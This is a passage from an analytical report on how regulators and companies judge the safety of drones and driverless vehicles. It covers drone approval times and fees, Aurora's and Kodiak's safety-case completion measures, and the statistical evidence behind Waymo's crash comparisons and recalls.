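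The FAA has nevertheless approved many flights. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* reports that approvals for flights beyond the pilot's sight rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. A policy memo, Knudsen Industrial Strategy Fellowship's *Accelerating Real-World Autonomy to Secure Global Market Leadership*, claims that the FAA approves fewer than 1% of waivers each year. At that rate, 26,870 approvals would have required about 2.7 million requests, so the claim is either wrong or about a much narrower group of applications. The memo's complaint that companies repeat the same demonstrations to satisfy slightly different regulations is more plausible. Its writer works for a company that builds tools for evaluating autonomous systems, so she has a commercial interest in the standardised testing she recommends.

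The FAA proposed a rule called Part 108 in August 2025 to make these flights routine. Congress had given it 16 months from the proposal to issue the final version. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the FAA missed that deadline on 7 December 2026. The next day, the White House office that reviews regulations still had the rule, which had been there since 10 July. The drone industry's trade association wants the government to publish the rule immediately because operators have planned around the deadline.

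Private pilots object to the part of the proposal that would sometimes require a crewed aircraft to give way to a drone if the aircraft doesn't broadcast its position. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions for aircraft using airports, flying in busy controlled airspace or flying over the most densely populated areas. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts.

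The dispute is partly about who must provide the protection. AOPA's proposal would require drone companies to build sensors that can detect an aircraft that isn't transmitting, and to prove that they work. Under the FAA's proposal, a drone could rely more on radio signals, but a pilot without a transmitter would have to notice a small drone in time to give way. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026.

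### Approval times, costs and complaints

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) reports its recent performance in the UK CAA's *Service standards*. Together with earlier UK CAA figures, this gives three quarters of data on SORA:

| Quarter of 2026 | Applications | Approvals | Issued in under 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 62 | 18 | 50% |
| April to June | 75 | 34 | 12.5% |
| July to September | 79 | 56 | 30% |

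Over the nine months, the CAA received 216 applications and approved 108. Approvals tripled, but most of those in the last two quarters took at least 90 days. A regulator that clears a backlog of old applications will issue more late approvals, so the CAA didn't necessarily become slower after March.

The UK CAA's *Charges for a UK SORA-based Operational Authorisation* lists fees that rise with the SAIL. If UK SORA put the inspection drone at the same levels, the company would pay £13,840 for a 12-month authorisation at SAIL IV, about £10,400 at SAIL III or £3,806 at SAIL II. The CAA charges £346 for each extra hour of assessment. Calculating the SAIL is free, so a company can compare designs before it applies.

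The fees are probably a small part of the total cost. Astris Law, a firm writing about the Australian version, says that the biggest costs never appear on the regulator's invoice and that the safety case determines the schedule. The firm may benefit from making the process sound difficult, but operators have to pay for most of the tests, manuals and training before an authority can assess them.

In Australia, a senator asked whether approvals for complex drone flights took more than a year. CASA's *Question on notice no. 185* gives a median of 83 days over the previous three months and says novel operations could take longer. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. Renewals and changes to complex approvals for flights beyond the pilot's sight averaged 51 days, so an operator whose safety improvement requires such a change could wait about seven weeks to use it.

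Critics also complain that the same flight can get different answers in different countries. ATC Network's *The essential role of quantitative data*, which promotes a consultancy's guide, calls SORA 2.0 a "regulatory lottery" because it relied on subjective descriptions. Version 2.5 uses numerical population bands, and EASA (2025) said it would leave less room for interpretation and require less evidence for most flights within the pilot's sight. The transition has also varied by country. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) left the older version in force. Finland accepted both versions in January 2026, according to Traficom's *EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology* (2026), while Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025) set 31 March 2026 as the last day for new applications under the older version.

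ARPAS-UK, a British drone trade body, says that for simpler flights a full SORA application is "most likely disproportionate" and too difficult for many operators. It wants the CAA to do more of the analysis once and publish standard recipes for operators to follow. One already exists for common flights within the pilot's sight, and an application takes 25 minutes on average. DroneXL (2026) reports that the CAA has also assessed the risks at four test sites in advance, up to SAIL II, so that companies can reuse the results.

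Australia is trying to save time by letting some drone operators assess new flight areas themselves. CASA began a 12-month trial in October 2025, which covered 19 areas and eight organisations by March 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace. The first company to join, RocketDNA (2025), says self-assessment cuts its deployment time from months to days. CASA can learn whether this is safe by checking a sample of the areas itself and counting how often the operators underestimated the risk.

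## Driverless trucks: no launch until the safety case is closed

In 2025 a company could run a driverless heavy truck between Dallas and Houston without the kind of approval it would need from an aviation authority to fly an inspection drone over a European town. Federal law already allowed driverless trucks, as did Texas and most other states, according to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025). Aurora, which develops self-driving systems for trucks, set up its own deployment gate, a decision point that a system may not pass until someone has accepted the stated evidence. In *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations*, Aurora promised not to start driverless runs until it had closed its safety case.

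Aurora closed its safety case in April 2025, before it began regular driverless deliveries on 27 April. It is harder to tell how demanding the safety case was, because Aurora itself wrote the claims, set the standard of proof and judged the evidence.

### One claim with five branches

The claim at the top of the case is that Aurora's vehicles "are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora's *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) divides it into five branches, and Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the work that belongs to each:

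| Branch | What Aurora has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The truck is safe when everything works | It detects other traffic and responds to it |
| Fail-safe | The truck is safe when something breaks | It detects the fault and finds a safe place to stop |
| Continuously improving | The company finds and fixes serious safety problems | It tracks indicators that give early warning |
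| Resilient | The truck is safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | It can withstand a cyberattack |
| Trustworthy | The company itself deserves trust | It has a safety management system |

Much of the ensurance that replaces a human driver belongs to the fail-safe branch. The launch trucks have backup braking, steering and power, and they pull over if rain or dust blocks the sensors and the cleaning jets can't clear them.

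Aurora writes a separate safety case for each use of its system. When a trained operator sits in the cab, the case includes claims about how the company hires and trains operators and whether they can control the vehicle. The driverless case replaces those claims with claims about what the truck does by itself, which Aurora has to support. Aurora had completed several cases for supervised trucks before it closed the driverless one.

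To close a claim, Aurora follows four steps:

1. The team writes a "definition of done", which states what evidence the claim needs.
2. Teams across the company gather that evidence, such as road results, simulations or a redundant part.
3. Aurora's safety case leads assess the evidence and can demand more.
4. Aurora closes the claim once the evidence meets or exceeds expectations.

The first step is a useful safeguard because a team that has to say in advance what would count as success can less easily set aside a bad result for a better one. The crew of Deepwater Horizon did this when they got an alarming pressure reading and then accepted a second test that looked better. The third step is weaker because the leads work for the company whose launch they may be delaying.

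Once the safety case was closed, Aurora's leaders still had to decide whether to launch. They also reviewed how well the system performed for customers, along with business and legal questions, and the chief executive, Chris Urmson, was accountable for the decision. Aurora had rehearsed the whole process several times to check that it would not produce a "go" by mistake. It planned to cut the crew from two operators to one, then run an empty truck with no operator, and only then haul freight.

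### What Aurora used as evidence

Road testing covers common situations well because trucks meet them all the time. For rare events, Aurora relied heavily on simulation, where it could repeat a dangerous scenario many times with different speeds, distances and lane positions. Some tests put the truck in a situation it hadn't caused, where a collision was already likely.

Aurora also simulated real fatal collisions on I-45, the highway between Dallas and Houston, replacing the vehicle that had started each one with its own system. None of the collisions happened in the simulation. This is decent evidence that the truck avoids the mistakes people make, but it can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, because human drivers caused every crash in the sample. Uber, for example, could not have learned from human crashes that its car might keep reclassifying a pedestrian until it hit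 her.

The company also tracked the share of loads that reached their destination without on-site help. Aurora expected about 90% at launch and never expected 100%, because a blown tyre will always need someone to change it. In the first quarter of 2025, 95% of loads running the launch software needed no such help. This measures reliability more than safety, because a truck that stops for a damaged tyre has behaved correctly. It also depends on Aurora's judgement, because the company doesn't count help that its own analysis later finds unnecessary.

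Even so, it reflected a problem that a count of finished claims could miss. In the first two weeks of October 2024, a software problem made so many trucks need help that the figure for the whole quarter was 79% instead of 88%. If Aurora carried about the same number of loads each week, only about 30% of the loads in those two weeks were delivered without on-site help. At the end of the same month, Aurora reported that its safety case was 97% complete.

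### The last seven points

The 97% came from Aurora's Autonomy Readiness Measure (ARM), which the company defines as a weighted measure of completeness across all the claims in the safety case for its launch route. In its simplest form, such a measure would be

ARM = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where w is the weight of a claim and c is 1 if the claim is closed and 0 if it is open.

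Aurora had originally aimed to launch at the end of 2023. In January 2024, the ARM was at 93%. It reached 97% at the end of October 2024 and 99% at the end of January 2025, and Aurora closed the remaining software and vehicle claims in April. The last seven points took about 15 months, including two to three months for the final point.

The finish may be slow because some claims are about the whole truck running its final software, so engineers can't close them until nearly everything else is done. A late change to the software can also force them to repeat a test. Aurora attributes the rise from 97% to 99% to closing several software claims, but the percentage doesn't show why those claims were still open. The software may have worked before the team could prove it, in which case Aurora was waiting for assurance, or it may not yet have worked well enough, in which case Aurora was waiting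 for ensurance.

The delay was expensive in either case. Aurora used about $142 million of operating cash in the first quarter of 2025, or roughly $47 million a month. That figure covers the whole company, not just the safety case, but it helps explain why investors wanted to know how much work was left.

### Why 99% complete is not 99% safe

A safety case supports its top claim only if all the necessary claims beneath it hold. Suppose the only open claim is that the backup steering takes over when the main steering fails. Aurora hopes to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, and its busiest trucks are on course to cover 225,000 miles a year each. At that rate the fleet would drive 45 million miles a year. If the main steering failed once every 5 million miles, the trucks would need the backup nine times a year, often at highway speed. Even with an ARM of 99%, people driving nearby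 would be in danger if the backup didn't work.

Even at 100%, the truck could still crash. The top claim is only that the truck is acceptably safe, so some residual risk remains, and a hazard may be missing from the case.

The percentage is also a poor guide to how much work is left. A case might have 100 equally weighted claims, of which 90 take one week of work each and ten take 20 weeks each. A team that closes the easy ones first reaches 90% after 90 weeks of work, with 200 weeks still to go. Weighting can correct this, but investors who want to predict the launch date need weights based on effort, while somebody worried about a crash needs weights based on risk. In its letters to shareholders, Aurora calls the measure weighted but doesn't explain the weights.

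Reporting the number to investors adds a temptation to look less hard for new hazards, or to fit them into claims that are already closed. If a company has closed 990 of 1,000 equally weighted claims and then discovers a hazard that needs 20 new ones, its ARM falls from 99% to about 97%. The share price may fall too, even though the engineers have done exactly what a safety case is supposed to make them do.

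Aurora's record is evidence against the worst version of this worry. Aurora missed its first target by well over a year, and a company that only wanted to reach 100% would probably not have taken that long.

The companies reply that the measure makes the remaining work visible. Aurora presents it as a form of transparency that no competitor offered at the time. Don Burnette, who runs the rival company Kodiak, makes the argument in Kodiak AI (2026): "we know exactly what stands between us and driver-out long-haul operations". This is a good reason for a company to maintain such a list for internal use, since managers can see which claims are open and assign engineers to them. Outsiders see only the percentage. They would learn more from the names of the open claims and the number added or reopened since the last report. An occasional drop in the percentage would be a good sign, because it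 would suggest that the company was still adding or reopening claims.

### Kodiak at 99%

Kodiak also calls its measure the ARM, but defines it as the percentage of claims and evidence that are "materially complete". Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) describes it as the share that Kodiak "considers" materially complete, which makes it clearer that Kodiak makes the judgement.

Like Aurora, Kodiak writes a separate safety case for each setting. It has run driverless trucks in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region, since December 2024. According to Kodiak AI's *best of 2025*, in November 2025 the ARM was 100% for this industrial work and 78% for long-haul driving. The gap is reasonable because the oilfield trucks drive slowly. A truck needs almost five times the braking distance at 65 mph that it needs at 30 mph, so even a long record at low speed leaves much of the highway case to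 prove.

Kodiak's long-haul figure rose to 84% in February 2026, 86% in April and 91% in July. From there it moved much faster than Aurora's had:

| Stage | Aurora | Kodiak |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | January 2024 | August 2026 |
| 96–97% | October 2024 | September 2026 |
| 99% | January 2025 | October 2026 |
| 100% | April 2025 | Not announced by early December 2026 |

Aurora took a year to get from 93% to 99%, and Kodiak took two months. Kodiak may have been more efficient, left easier work until the end, or divided and weighted its claims differently. Each company's percentage is based on its own list of claims, so the figures don't show which truck was closer to being safe. PlusAI, another developer of self-driving trucks, has reported 93.4%, which can't be compared with the others either, and the decimal place implies more precision than a count of self-judged claims can have.

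Kodiak had not launched its driverless highway service by early December 2026. In September its trucks were completing the run between Dallas and Houston without the safety observer taking control, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). The company planned to remove the observer by the end of the year and carry freight for IKEA. On 1 December, *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) still described the launch as approaching. The next day, *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reported that Kodiak would start only once the whole safety case was complete.

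At the three points a month that Kodiak gained in September and October, the last point should have taken about ten days. If it takes as long as Aurora's did, the launch will slip to the very end of the year or into January. Kodiak also has customers waiting. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Lines Up Fleets for Driverless Trucking* (2026) reports that Kodiak announced a binding agreement to equip 75 trucks for the carrier DTL Transport two days before it announced 99%. The deal makes a safety problem found late more expensive, and Kodiak's response to one would be better evidence of how its launch gate works than the percentage is.

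### What Aurora had to prove again

When Aurora launched, its closed safety case covered one route, in daylight and clear weather, with two types of trailer. This narrow operational design domain kept the first trucks away from harder conditions and reduced what Aurora had to prove. By 8 May 2025, the trucks had driven just over 4,000 miles without a driver. Aurora planned to add night driving, rain, heavy wind and new routes in the second half of the year, and expected each to need only "incremental validation".

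The structure of the argument suggests what each change leaves intact:

| Change | Evidence that may still apply | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New route | Brakes, backup systems, company procedures | Maps, junctions, roadworks, places to pull over |
| Night driving | Brakes, maps, backup systems | What the cameras can detect, and whether others can see a stopped truck |
| Rain | Maps, company procedures | Stopping distance, sensor range, sensor cleaning |
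| New sensors and computer | Library of test scenarios, maps | Detection range, computing speed, response to faults |
| New model of truck | Library of test scenarios, maps | Braking, steering, backup power, position of the sensors |

Improving the truck can reduce the work of proving it safe, for example in rain. Suppose a truck travels at 29 metres per second (65 mph), takes half a second to react, and brakes at 4 m/s² on a dry road or 2.5 m/s² on a wet one. By the formula used for the warehouse vehicle, it needs about 120 m to stop in the dry and 183 m in the wet. Aurora's first long-range lidar could detect objects more than 450 m away, which the company says gave the truck nearly nine seconds more warning than a conventional lidar. At 29 m/s, this implies that the conventional lidar reaches about 190 m, barely enough for a wet road. Aurora's lidar could lose half its range in rain and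 still detect objects in time for the truck to stop. The extra range is ensurance, and because of it Aurora also needs less precise measurements of how rain affects the lidar to support the claim that the truck can stop in time.

New routes seem to have become much quicker to approve. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that the company validated driverless runs between Dallas and Laredo within six weeks of its first supervised runs there. A reusable safety case should make this possible, and a new stretch of Texas highway has much in common with an old one. However, Aurora again judged for itself whether six weeks was enough. The same letter reports more than 370,000 driverless miles without a collision that Aurora attributed to its system. By the arithmetic used for the warehouse detector, this rules out only rates above about one such collision in 124,000 miles,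 and fatal crashes are far rarer.

Changing the hardware required more work because much of the old evidence described a different machine. Aurora's second generation of equipment has a lidar with a range of one kilometre, better sensor cleaning and a more efficient computer, and the company expected it to cost less than half as much as the first. Most of these changes should make the truck safer or more reliable, but Aurora still tested the new equipment on the road, on a track and in the laboratory while it prepared a new software release. The company had planned to introduce the equipment in the second quarter of 2026. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported the launch on 23 July, about three weeks after the quarter ended.

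### The observer in the cab

The new trucks were also meant to remove the need for a person in the driver's seat, which the safety case had not done. Within weeks of the 2025 launch, PACCAR, which made the earlier trucks, had asked Aurora to put someone in the seat because the base vehicle contained some prototype parts. Aurora agreed, although it maintained that the truck was safe without anyone there.

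Aurora had closed its safety case, but PACCAR, which knew the base truck best, still wanted somebody in the cab. PACCAR may have doubted the evidence about its own prototype parts, or it may have accepted the evidence and worried about its reputation or liability after a crash. More assurance might have removed the first concern but probably not the second. Either way, an ARM of 100% showed only that the safety case had convinced Aurora, though a safety case is supposed to convince other people.

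The observer made the service less useful to customers hoping to save on labour, but the trucks kept running. Aurora continued to call the miles driverless because the observer was not there to drive. The term is defensible but easy to misread, since a person was probably on board for most of the 370,000 miles. The replacement fleet, based on a truck from another manufacturer, International, arrived about 14 months after PACCAR's request.

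### Which delays came from the evidence

The delays in driverless trucking had several causes, and more testing would have shortened only some of them:

| Delay | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Aurora launched about 16 months after its first target | Unfinished software, unfinished proof, or both |
| An observer stayed in Aurora's cabs for about 14 months | A partner's request about prototype hardware |
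| Aurora's second-generation trucks missed their planned quarter by about three weeks | New equipment that needed fresh evidence |
| Aurora and Kodiak could not test heavy trucks in California until August 2026 | State law |

California issued its first permits only days after the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to have the rules repealed, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). Until the state changed its rules, a better safety case would not have helped Aurora there, because the company had nowhere to submit one.

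A dispute over warning devices had little effect on the launch. When a truck breaks down on an American highway, federal rules require the driver to place reflective triangles or flares behind it within ten minutes. A driverless truck can't do this. Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, to let it test flashing beacons on the cab instead. The agency refused in December 2024, after about two years, and Aurora asked a federal court to make it reconsider. Aurora told investors that the launch would go ahead anyway. It had enough trucks on the route to comply by other means, and was developing alternative technology.

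The company had a fair complaint about the standard of proof. It says that the triangle rule is more than 50 years old, that no research supported it, and that the FMCSA acknowledges it has never run experiments on whether such devices improve safety. Placing triangles also requires a person to walk along the edge of a highway. The agency was therefore favoring an untested measure over an alternative that had data behind it. But the data came from the company that wanted the exemption, and a regulator has good reason to be careful when a stopped truck might be hard to see. A trial on a closed road could compare how early approaching drivers notice the beacons and the triangles when they don't know what to expect.

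The federal government may eventually make some of these decisions instead of the companies. Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*, reports that the US Department of Transportation plans regulations for driverless trucks, freight corridors that cross state lines and federal safety standards. If those standards specify what evidence a driverless truck needs, Aurora and Kodiak will no longer write every definition of done themselves.

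## Waymo: how much driving shows that a car is safe

Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have gone hundreds of times as far without a human driver as Aurora's, so researchers can compare their crash rate directly with that of human drivers. But Waymo had to decide whether its cars were safe before they had driven those miles, and researchers still can't tell from those miles how often the cars will be involved in fatal crashes.

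### Why deaths take so long to count

Road deaths are rare per mile. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, start from the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They ask how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. The formula is the one for the warehouse detector, with miles in place of people:

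n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

A car that kills at a fifth of the human rate would still have a 45% chance of failing this test. Passing only shows that a car is probably no worse than human drivers.

Showing that a car is better takes far more driving, because the developer has to tell two low rates apart despite random variation. Kalra and Paddock consider a car whose true death rate, λ, is 20% below the human rate, λ₀. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the developer needs

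n = λ[(1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ)]² ≈ 11 billion miles.

The expected number of deaths over that distance is about 124 at the human rate and 99 at the car's rate. Chance alone often moves a count of 99 up or down by ten, so the two rates would be hard to tell apart in a much shorter test. For a 5% improvement, the required distance rises to 215 billion miles.

Large improvements are easier to establish. If a car were 80% safer than human drivers, a test of about 580 million miles that allows two deaths would be enough, and the car would have an 87% chance of passing. But 580 million miles is still too far to drive before launch. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed other kinds of evidence, and that some uncertainty would remain even then.

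### What Waymo used before it had the miles

Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and its cars drove about 74,000 miles there without a human driver that year. At the human fatality rate, that distance would result in about 0.0008 deaths. Even the first million driverless miles provided little evidence about safety. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions that a human driver would typically have reported to the police. That count is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.2 and 7 per million miles, a range that includes the human rate of about 4 on similar roads.

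The company therefore had to rely on other evidence. According to its safety hub, a website with its crash data and methods, Waymo checks each new software release against acceptance criteria that cover the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the way Waymo runs the fleet. Waymo separately uses a safety case to examine whether these checks are adequate. The aim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", and Waymo decides what counts as unreasonable, much as Aurora wrote its own definitions of done.

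Waymo also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Like Aurora's simulations of crashes on I-45, these tests can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

Waymo also compared its collision avoidance with a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the hazard. This is a harder standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. However, the comparison covers only the conflicts that Waymo chose to test.

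Waymo then releases its cars in stages. In a new city, they first drive with a trained specialist at the wheel, then without one but only for employees, and finally for the public. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it was about to start the employee stage in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. At each stage, Waymo gathers evidence about local roads before exposing more people to the cars.

Outside audits cover parts of the operation. When a car can't interpret a situation, it can request information from a person at a remote centre. Waymo says that an independent auditor found this programme in line with industry practice. Such an audit is process evidence, which can establish that Waymo has sensible procedures for its remote staff but can't guarantee that the staff will always give the car the right answer.

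### Combining earlier evidence with miles

RAND's calculation leaves out what engineers learn from simulations and design reviews. Conservative Bayesian inference can include it. An assessor first states a limited belief, for example 90% confidence that the car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. Where that belief leaves something unspecified, the method assumes whatever is least favourable to the car.

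Let p be the human death rate per mile, ε the lower rate that the assessor believes the car achieves, and θ the assessor's confidence in that belief. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers should be at least

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

The formula describes the worst case, in which the car is either only just as safe as the assessor believed or, if the assessor is wrong, only slightly more dangerous than a human driver. A car that is only slightly more dangerous is hard to detect because it will often finish the test without a death.

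With ε at a tenth of the human rate, the distance depends heavily on the earlier evidence:

| Confidence before the test that the car is at least ten times safer | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

Strong earlier evidence cuts RAND's 275 million miles by almost three-quarters. But the 90% is the assessor's judgement, and there is no accepted formula for turning simulations and design reviews into a percentage. The method makes conservative assumptions about whatever the assessor did not specify, but it accepts the 90% as given. It also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same throughout the test, whereas Waymo regularly changes its software and adds new cities.

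The belief that a car is at least ten times safer than human drivers allows for a car that never kills anyone. The least favourable reading puts the whole 90% on that perfect car, so a single death rules it out. To avoid this, the assessor must also set a limit on how safe the car could be. If the limit is 100 times safer, one death raises the distance in the first row from 76 million miles to about 500 million.

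### What the crash record shows

Injuries are common enough for miles alone to be informative. The safety hub covers 220.6 million driverless miles to the end of March 2026. The counts below follow from its published rates and reductions, and the intervals treat the human benchmark as exact:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
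| Serious injury or death | 3 | 50 | 94% | 83–99% |
| Any injury | 156 | 863 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 66 | 371 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Pedestrian injured | 6 | 81 | 93% | 84–97% |

Waymo's newest figures, published in September 2026, cover more than 270 million miles driven by the end of June. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. It estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes and, assuming at least one injured person in each, says that at least 841 people avoided injury.

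The benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic data for the places where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury crash figure for human drivers, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This adjustment is uncertain, but without it the reduction would still be about 73%.

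The comparison includes every crash, whoever was at fault. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, where the reduction was only 48%, compared with 96% at intersections. Waymo can't do much about a driver who hits a stopped car from behind, although a car that brakes unexpectedly can make such a crash more likely.

Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, reach a similar result by a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They read 977 crash reports from companies with driverless cars and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.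 Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

The two analyses agree on injuries overall but differ on San Francisco. Waymo compares its cars there with a human rate of 7.25 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's benchmark adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use an average for the wider urban area, but they also exclude many minor Waymo crashes, so both crash rates in their comparison are lower. They found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix. The estimated benefit in any one city therefore depends a lot on the method, but the overall benefit is too large for these choices to explain.

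About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to injure, which accounts for part of the lower injury rate. But it doesn't explain the similar reduction in crashes that set off an airbag, since airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car.

Both comparisons combine miles from many software versions, so neither isolates the current one. Waymo combines them because dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group. But the overall reduction has been fairly stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an early comparison, at 7.1 million miles, had already found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes.

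### Whether the data settle fatal crashes

Waymo's 270 million miles are almost exactly the distance that RAND calculated, but this is little evidence of safety because RAND's test requires no deaths at all and its benchmark covers every kind of American road. Waymo says it doesn't yet report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

Teoh and colleagues provide a closer benchmark. On the city roads they studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than RAND's rate partly because a crash that kills one person may involve several vehicles. At that rate, a fleet would be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

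One would expect about six fatal crashes over 270 million miles. Waymo would need to have been in no more than one for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, so a speeding driver who kills somebody by hitting a stopped Waymo could change whether the difference is significant.

The strong result for "serious injury or worse" makes a lower death rate likely, because serious injuries and deaths share many causes. It isn't proof, since a self-driving car could have a rare fault that kills people without first causing many serious injuries.

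### Failures that barely change the average

A fleet with a low crash rate can still have a dangerous fault in a particular situation. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, traces the company's trouble with school buses to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Some cars stopped for a school bus as they should, but then drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out, because the software classified them as blocking the bus.

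The fault led to 12 citations between late September and mid-November but no collisions, so it did not raise Waymo's injury rate. Even a fatal crash would have barely changed that rate. It would have raised the count of injury crashes from 156 to 157, which is still 82% below the benchmark.

Waymo decided on 30 October to correct the fault outside its normal release schedule and began installing the new software on 5 November. It accepted less time for testing to improve safety sooner. This was reasonable while its cars were passing school buses, but Waymo could also have kept the cars away from bus stops before and after school until it had stronger evidence that the fix worked.

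Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether Waymo's software fix was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Opening an inquiry does not mean that NHTSA has found Waymo at fault. According to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

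One incident after the fix had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin in January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Testing the software's decision to stop would not have revealed this problem, because that part worked, so the safety case also had to cover the remote assistant.

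Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so Waymo might compare quite well with ordinary drivers even on this behaviour. Such a comparison can therefore offer little reassurance. Unlike one driver's carelessness, a single software fault can also appear across the whole fleet at once.

Later that month a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. One crash can't show that Waymo is worse than human drivers around schools. But investigators can still ask whether a careful driver would have gone more slowly there, because that doesn't depend on the fleet's average.

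Waymo has responded to some other failures by narrowing its operational design domain. In April 2026 an empty car detected a flooded stretch of road but drove into it at reduced speed. According to NHTSA's notice of the resulting recall, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy.

Freeways proved harder for Waymo, which began offering rides on them in November 2025. It paused those rides the following May, as Fox Business reported in *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. In the autumn its cars were again entering closed lanes. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without a collision. One car also used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic. California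 banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped driving on freeways nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over the closed lanes, and recalled them again because they didn't always stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

Waymo's published crash comparison leaves out freeways, so its figure of 82% fewer injury crashes was accurate for city streets but gave no direct evidence about driving through a construction zone at 65 mph. Removing freeway trips is effective ensurance, and it also means Waymo doesn't have to prove that its cars are safe on freeways, which it can't yet do.

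### What insurance claims add

Insurers also have records of crashes, because people file claims for damage and injury. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare its liability claims per mile with those of human drivers, counting claims from third parties such as other drivers and pedestrians. They adjusted the comparison by postal area.

The first study covered 3.8 million miles. It found 76% fewer claims for property damage and no claims for injury. The second covered 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin:

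| Compared with | Fewer property damage claims | Fewer injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven cars | 88% | 92% |
| Human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% | 90% |

The second row is useful because Waymo's cars are fairly new, and modern cars often have features such as automatic braking. The results suggest that having newer cars explains only a little of Waymo's advantage. The first study covered too few miles to show that Waymo never injures anyone. In the second study, which covered more miles, injury claims were 92% lower.

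Claims data complement police records because they can include crashes that the police never recorded. They also depend on who seems to be responsible, which Waymo's own comparison does not account for. But an injured person may not claim, and a serious claim can take years to settle. Waymo's cameras may also discourage weak or false claims, which would lower its claim rate without making its driving any safer. Swiss Re carried out the studies with Waymo, so they are less independent than the analysis by Teoh and colleagues.

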